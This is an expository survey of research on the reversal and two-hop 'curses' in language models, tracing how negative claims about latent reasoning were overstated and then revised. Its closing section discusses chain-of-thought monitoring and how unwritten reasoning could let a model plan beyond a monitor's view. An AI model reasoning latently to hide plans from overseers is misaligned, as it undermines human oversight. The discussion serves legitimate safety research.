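| Golovneva and colleagues | A reversed copy of the training text | 89.7–99.0% on name-first facts, up from 0% | None, because the training text has the description before the name |
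| Lampinen and colleagues | The model's own in-context inferences added to the training data | Improved reversal | None, because the inferences include reversed facts |
| Lv and colleagues | Filling in blanks instead of next-token prediction | 68–88%, up from 0% | None, because the model practises predicting the source from the target |
| *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* | A diffusion model instead of an autoregressive one | 33.9–55.7% in one-layer models, against 0% | None, for the same reason, and because the model isn't autoregressive |
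| Coda-Forno and colleagues | A copy of each sentence with blanks before the complete one | 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, up from near 0% | None, because accuracy falls to 0% without practice in predicting the source |
| Ma and colleagues | Added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" | About 50%, up from 0% | Scope 4 as worded, unless the added sentences count as reverse statements |

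## How negative claims are overstated and revised

In November 2024, Balesni, Korbak and Evans, who had co-written *The Reversal Curse*, made a similarly worded negative claim in *The Two-Hop Curse*, subtitled "LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C". In 2025 they gave up the general claim, although their original measurements remained valid.

### Joining two invented facts

Suppose a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. A two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born. The model has to get from Russ to Showing through Hay, the bridge entity, whose name isn't in the question. (The invented names are ordinary words so that each bridge name is a single token.) The model can write "Hay" in a chain of thought before answering, or answer immediately, which researchers call latent reasoning.

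Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains like this one, each with three names and two facts. They fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of every fact, with the two facts of a chain in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn the task. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

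Without a chain of thought, the models answered those questions no better than chance. Their loss was the same on the right answers as on shuffled answers, so they gave the right answer no higher probability than the answer to some other question. This comparison covers 243 chains, about eight times the 30 facts in Experiment 1 on reversal.

The models had learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but this is a limited control because the researchers tested those facts with the same questions they had used in training. The chain-of-thought results are a better control. When the models could write down the bridge entity, they did well on the held-out chains, so they could retrieve both facts to answer a question they had never seen.

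The training could have favoured generalisation more. It had 450 two-hop questions for 1,386 facts, about one for every three, whereas Wang and colleagues' small models generalised fastest with 18 examples that joined facts for each single fact. The open models were also trained on the data only once, so the experiment could not have detected grokking. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that their ratio might be too low to make a model learn to join facts, but pointed out that the ratio in pretraining data may be no better.

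### Two attempts to remove the obstacle

A transformer processes text through its layers in a fixed order. If it stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20, it will have passed the birthplace by the time it identifies Hay as Russ's spouse. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in a usable order about half the time. Accuracy should then have been around 50%, so a wrong order could not by itself explain a score at chance.

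Researchers trained the first fact of each chain into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second fact into higher layers, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy on the held-out chains did not improve.

They also tried to make the model identify the bridge entity internally. They added a loss term that rewarded the model if its internal state after reading a description such as "Russ's spouse" either predicted the name "Hay" or resembled the name's vector. They applied this term at layer 10 of 32, which had worked best in a preliminary search, but it did not help either.

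This second attempt failed, but it could not show whether identifying the bridge entity would have been enough, because the model had not learned to identify it in new questions. The extra loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions.

Balesni and colleagues speculated about a different cause. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains the model to output Hay, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond to Hay as an input. The internal state that makes the model output a name may not be one it can use to look up another fact. This explanation has held up better than the claim in their paper's subtitle.

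### What broke the general claim

By the time of the revised paper, the results depended on how a model had acquired the two facts:

| Source of the two facts | Result without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate fine-tuning documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same fine-tuning document | Above chance, unless many other facts came between them |
| Both invented, in the same prompt | Success |
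| One invented, the other known from pretraining | About 20% on average over 17 datasets |

The 2024 paper already reported the successes with a shared document or prompt, and its conclusion limited the Two-Hop Curse to facts that a model learns separately. The subtitle omits this limit, so anyone who read only the title would have seen a stronger claim than the paper supported.

The shared-document result is also less clear than it looks in the table. A reader objected that a model might associate names and cities from the same document without using the marriage, and one author agreed that this might not count as true reasoning. When facts about three other chains separated the two relevant facts, accuracy dropped to about 5%. With ten chains, it was at chance, although the loss was still lower than on shuffled answers. The reader repeated the three-chain experiment with a different random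 seed and got about 25%, which suggests that accuracy varies a lot between training runs.

Combining an invented fact with a known one gives better evidence. In one dataset, the models learned that an invented person, Zara Hughes-Marsjanska, worked at a real bridge, and then had to name the city where she worked. Since she does not exist, no pretraining document could have mentioned her with that city. The models had to combine the new fact about her with what they already knew about the bridge's location.

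An average of 20% is low, and results varied greatly between kinds of question. But the 2024 subtitle covers any two facts that a model learns separately, so systematic success with one kind of question is enough to refute it. The experiment does not show that models can join facts in general, because the invented fact always came first in the chain and the models never had to use a newly learned fact for the second step.

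The second version of the paper carried a notice that recent research contradicted key claims. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* replaced it in 2025 and concluded that language models can reason this way. It still reported that models fail to combine two invented facts from separate documents, but it no longer extended that finding to facts in general.

### Spurious failures and spurious successes

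Balesni and colleagues concluded that experiments can produce both spurious failures and spurious successes. A model may fail because the experiment is artificial and differs too much from how developers train their best models. It may also seem to have joined two facts when it has relied on memorisation or a shortcut.

Spurious successes are common with facts about the real world. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because her name often appears near the name of her country. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

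Invented facts remove this shortcut, but they also give the model less exposure to each entity. A real city appears in many documents, as the answer to some questions and the subject of others, whereas each invented bridge entity appeared in only two facts and one possible two-hop question. One co-author suggested that a model might need to see an entity in many roles before it can use that entity as a bridge, but said the team had no good explanation for the difference.

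Calling these failures "spurious" is slightly misleading. The models did fail, and that matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model on new facts and expects it to combine them. The failures are misleading only when used as evidence about facts that models learn in other ways.

#### The exceptions have limits too

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could combine two facts with reasoning turned off. When the prompt stated both facts under invented names, among 16 other chains of facts, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. When the models had to remember real facts, their accuracy was 37% to 64%, even though they had correctly answered a separate question about each fact.

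The same models did much worse with a random network in the prompt. Given a list of links among 50 to 60 points, they could name a direct neighbour of a point almost every time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. This second task is harder than following a chain of facts about people, because the models had to search about 80 links and exclude direct neighbours. A claim that models can combine any facts in a prompt would therefore also be too broad.

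In a 2026 addition to Allen-Zhu and Li's series on the physics of language models, models of up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, did poorly even on a very easy prompt. The prompt had three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The best result, from 8-billion-parameter transformers, was about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage over guessing.

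These results can all be correct, because they come from models that differ in size and training, and from tasks that differ in how much a model has to search. But each would support a different general claim about whether language models can reason in two steps.

### From inability to cost

It is often more accurate to say what a model needs in order to learn a task than to say that it can't learn it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data* (EMNLP 2025), Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions that joined two, three or four facts. The models learned to answer without a chain of thought, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

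The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. If each extra hop multiplied it by ten, four-hop questions would need a hundred times as much data as two-hop ones. An experimenter with a fixed dataset could find that a model succeeds at two hops and fails at four, and mistake a shortage of data for a limit on what the model can learn. Yao and colleagues reduced the extra data needed by starting with easier questions, but could not eliminate it.

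*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compares how much two-hop information transformers of different sizes can store, and concludes that they have to learn each fact twice to answer without a chain of thought, but only once to answer with one. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results similarly suggest that models store forward and reverse facts as separate entries. In both cases, a model may have a fact in one form but not in the form that a question needs.

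#### Narrower failures that remain

Some negative findings have held up because researchers described the conditions more precisely. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them, even though it was trained to predict every token. A looped transformer, the kind Kohli and colleagues studied, did no better.

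Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped models that pass the bridge entity from one loop to the next in the same form as an input word. Two of the three designs answered almost every question when training covered only the answers. When training covered every token, as in ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then declined. Testing such a model only at the end of training would underestimate what it could do earlier, whereas in grokking, stopping training too soon can lead to an underestimate.

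*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar limit in stronger language. Its abstract states that models "always fail" when the second hop differs from those in training, but a few sentences later it presents a training method that substantially improves performance on those questions. Together, the two statements support a claim only about the usual training method, which is narrower than "always" suggests.

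### The same result as success and as failure

The name "Two-Hop Curse" is still used, although Balesni and colleagues have since removed it from their paper's title. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) cites the 2024 title and treats the curse as a problem that existing methods have failed to solve. Shi's tests include the datasets that combine an invented fact with a known one, the same datasets that led Balesni and colleagues to narrow their claim.

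After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3 8B answered 17% of these questions correctly. When Shi named the real entity, so that the model only had to supply the known fact, it answered 67% correctly. Fine-tuning thus reached about a quarter of the possible accuracy. Shi treats the 17% as a reproduction of the curse, although Balesni and colleagues had taken an average of about 20% as proof that models can join facts.

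Both readings are reasonable because they address different claims, and using one name for both causes confusion. Any systematic success contradicts the claim that models never join separately learned facts, but models could still join them much less often than their knowledge would allow.

#### Changing how a model stores the fact

Shi's experiments also help explain why the earlier interventions failed. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that someone is now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. Shi found that fine-tuning trained models to output "Japan" when asked about citizenship, but hardly changed their internal representation of "that person's country". Replacing only this representation with the model's own representation of the new country raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from below 30% to about 55%. Substituting the representation of an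 unrelated country did not have this effect.

Shi therefore added a term to the training loss:

L_read = ‖h(description) − e(entity)‖² / ‖e(entity)‖².

Here h is the model's internal state after it reads a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state after it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Minimising this term makes the model process the description more like the word "Japan". Another term keeps the model's processing of descriptions of other people unchanged, so that it does not start treating everyone as Japanese.

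With this method, Llama-3 8B answered 49% of the questions that combined an invented fact with a known one. With the extra losses from the 2024 paper, it answered only 16% to 22%, even though Shi applied them at the same position and layer. Those losses pulled the description towards the output or input form of a word, whereas Shi's method pulled it towards the state the model reaches after reading that word in a sentence. The 2024 experiments had therefore ruled out only two of many possible targets.

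The model already knew the second fact in every case, so Shi's results do not show whether the method would work if both facts were invented. The model would then have no established way of reading the bridge entity for training to copy.

### How the wording of the Reversal Curse changed

Berglund and colleagues revised the wording of their reversal claim. In the abstract of version 2 of their paper, in 2023, they wrote that models exhibit "a basic failure of logical deduction". The final abstract omits this. It keeps the more testable claim that models do not learn a common pattern in their training data, and adds that models can deduce the reverse when the fact is in the prompt.

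The revision was an improvement, because the experiments could not show whether a model had made a deduction. The reference to facts in the prompt also rules out the broadest misreading, that language models do not understand that "is" can work in both directions.

The title of the reversal curse paper still states that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", without naming a training method, a type of data or a range of model sizes. Balesni and colleagues copied the title's form a year later. They also wrote that their results hinted at a fundamental limit on latent reasoning, "similar to other limitations like the reversal curse". They were citing a finding about particular fine-tuned models as an example of a general limitation, which made the new limitation they suggested seem more plausible.

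Later papers also describe reversal in this way. Evans's primer does so despite the possible counterexample from identity statements, and Detkov and colleagues' abstract refers to "a fundamental limitation of current models". "Current" restricts the claim to existing models, but "fundamental" suggests a cause deeper than how developers happened to train them. A benchmark that measures how often existing models answer correctly can support "current" but not "fundamental".

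Negative claims often become overstated through small changes in wording. An experimenter observes that four models *failed* on a set of questions after a certain kind of training. In the paper's title, this becomes "LLMs fail", with no date or stated exceptions. Someone who cites the paper may then write that such models *cannot* do the task. Each restatement is shorter and easier to remember than the claim before it, but needs more evidence to support it.

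### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers in language technology tend to exaggerate its failures, partly in reaction to hype. They report a weakness in particular systems as a weakness of the whole technology, or keep citing it after better systems have appeared.

One example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. The result was sound for the systems of the time, but other researchers kept citing it as though it described current systems, even after newer models did much better on the same test.

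Old negative results are easy to misapply to newer systems because a failure seems to need no updating. When a system succeeds at a task, people expect its successors to succeed too, but a failure gives no similar reason to expect later systems to fail. A citation of a failure should therefore name the system and the year. GPT-3's zero scores on reversal are evidence about GPT-3, and researchers needed new experiments to find out whether Gemma 3 would fail too.

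Bowman was concerned that researchers who dismiss a technology's abilities lose credibility when users can see those abilities for themselves, which makes it harder to warn people about present harms. Dismissing these abilities may also leave society less prepared for more capable systems. On the other hand, people who overestimate how reliably a system can reason may trust it with decisions that it gets wrong.

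Correcting an overstated negative claim can lead researchers to understate the failure. One of the two-hop paper's authors wrote in an online discussion that the team had expected to find something like the Reversal Curse, and that they may have changed their minds too much when later results surprised them. A commenter had argued that a clear difference between how models and people learn from data is worth knowing, even if it appears only under certain conditions. That is a good argument for publishing the failure to combine two invented facts, provided that the conditions are stated with it.

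### Why inability claims matter for oversight

Many AI systems write out a chain of thought before they act, and developers can read it, or have another model read it, to look for harmful plans. This oversight is much stronger if a model cannot work out a complicated plan without writing it down. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues suggested that severe limits on latent (unwritten) reasoning would make AI agents easier to oversee and hidden goals less dangerous.

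Overstating a model's inability is risky here because it could lead developers to rely on a monitor when the model can reason without the monitor seeing it. The revised paper warns that the failures with invented facts alone could have made such monitoring look highly reliable.

Latent reasoning also seems to vary considerably between models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions that combine known facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions immediately, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models are not always better at this. In Detkov and colleagues' tests, accuracy from memory was at most 12% when a question combined four or more facts.

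For oversight, knowing how many reasoning steps a given model can take without writing them down, and how often, is more useful than knowing whether models can reason latently at all. Even that would be indirect evidence, because joining facts about chemistry and biography is very different from planning to deceive someone. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing the monitor itself by having agents attempt realistic tasks and checking whether a model that reads their reasoning catches the harmful ones.
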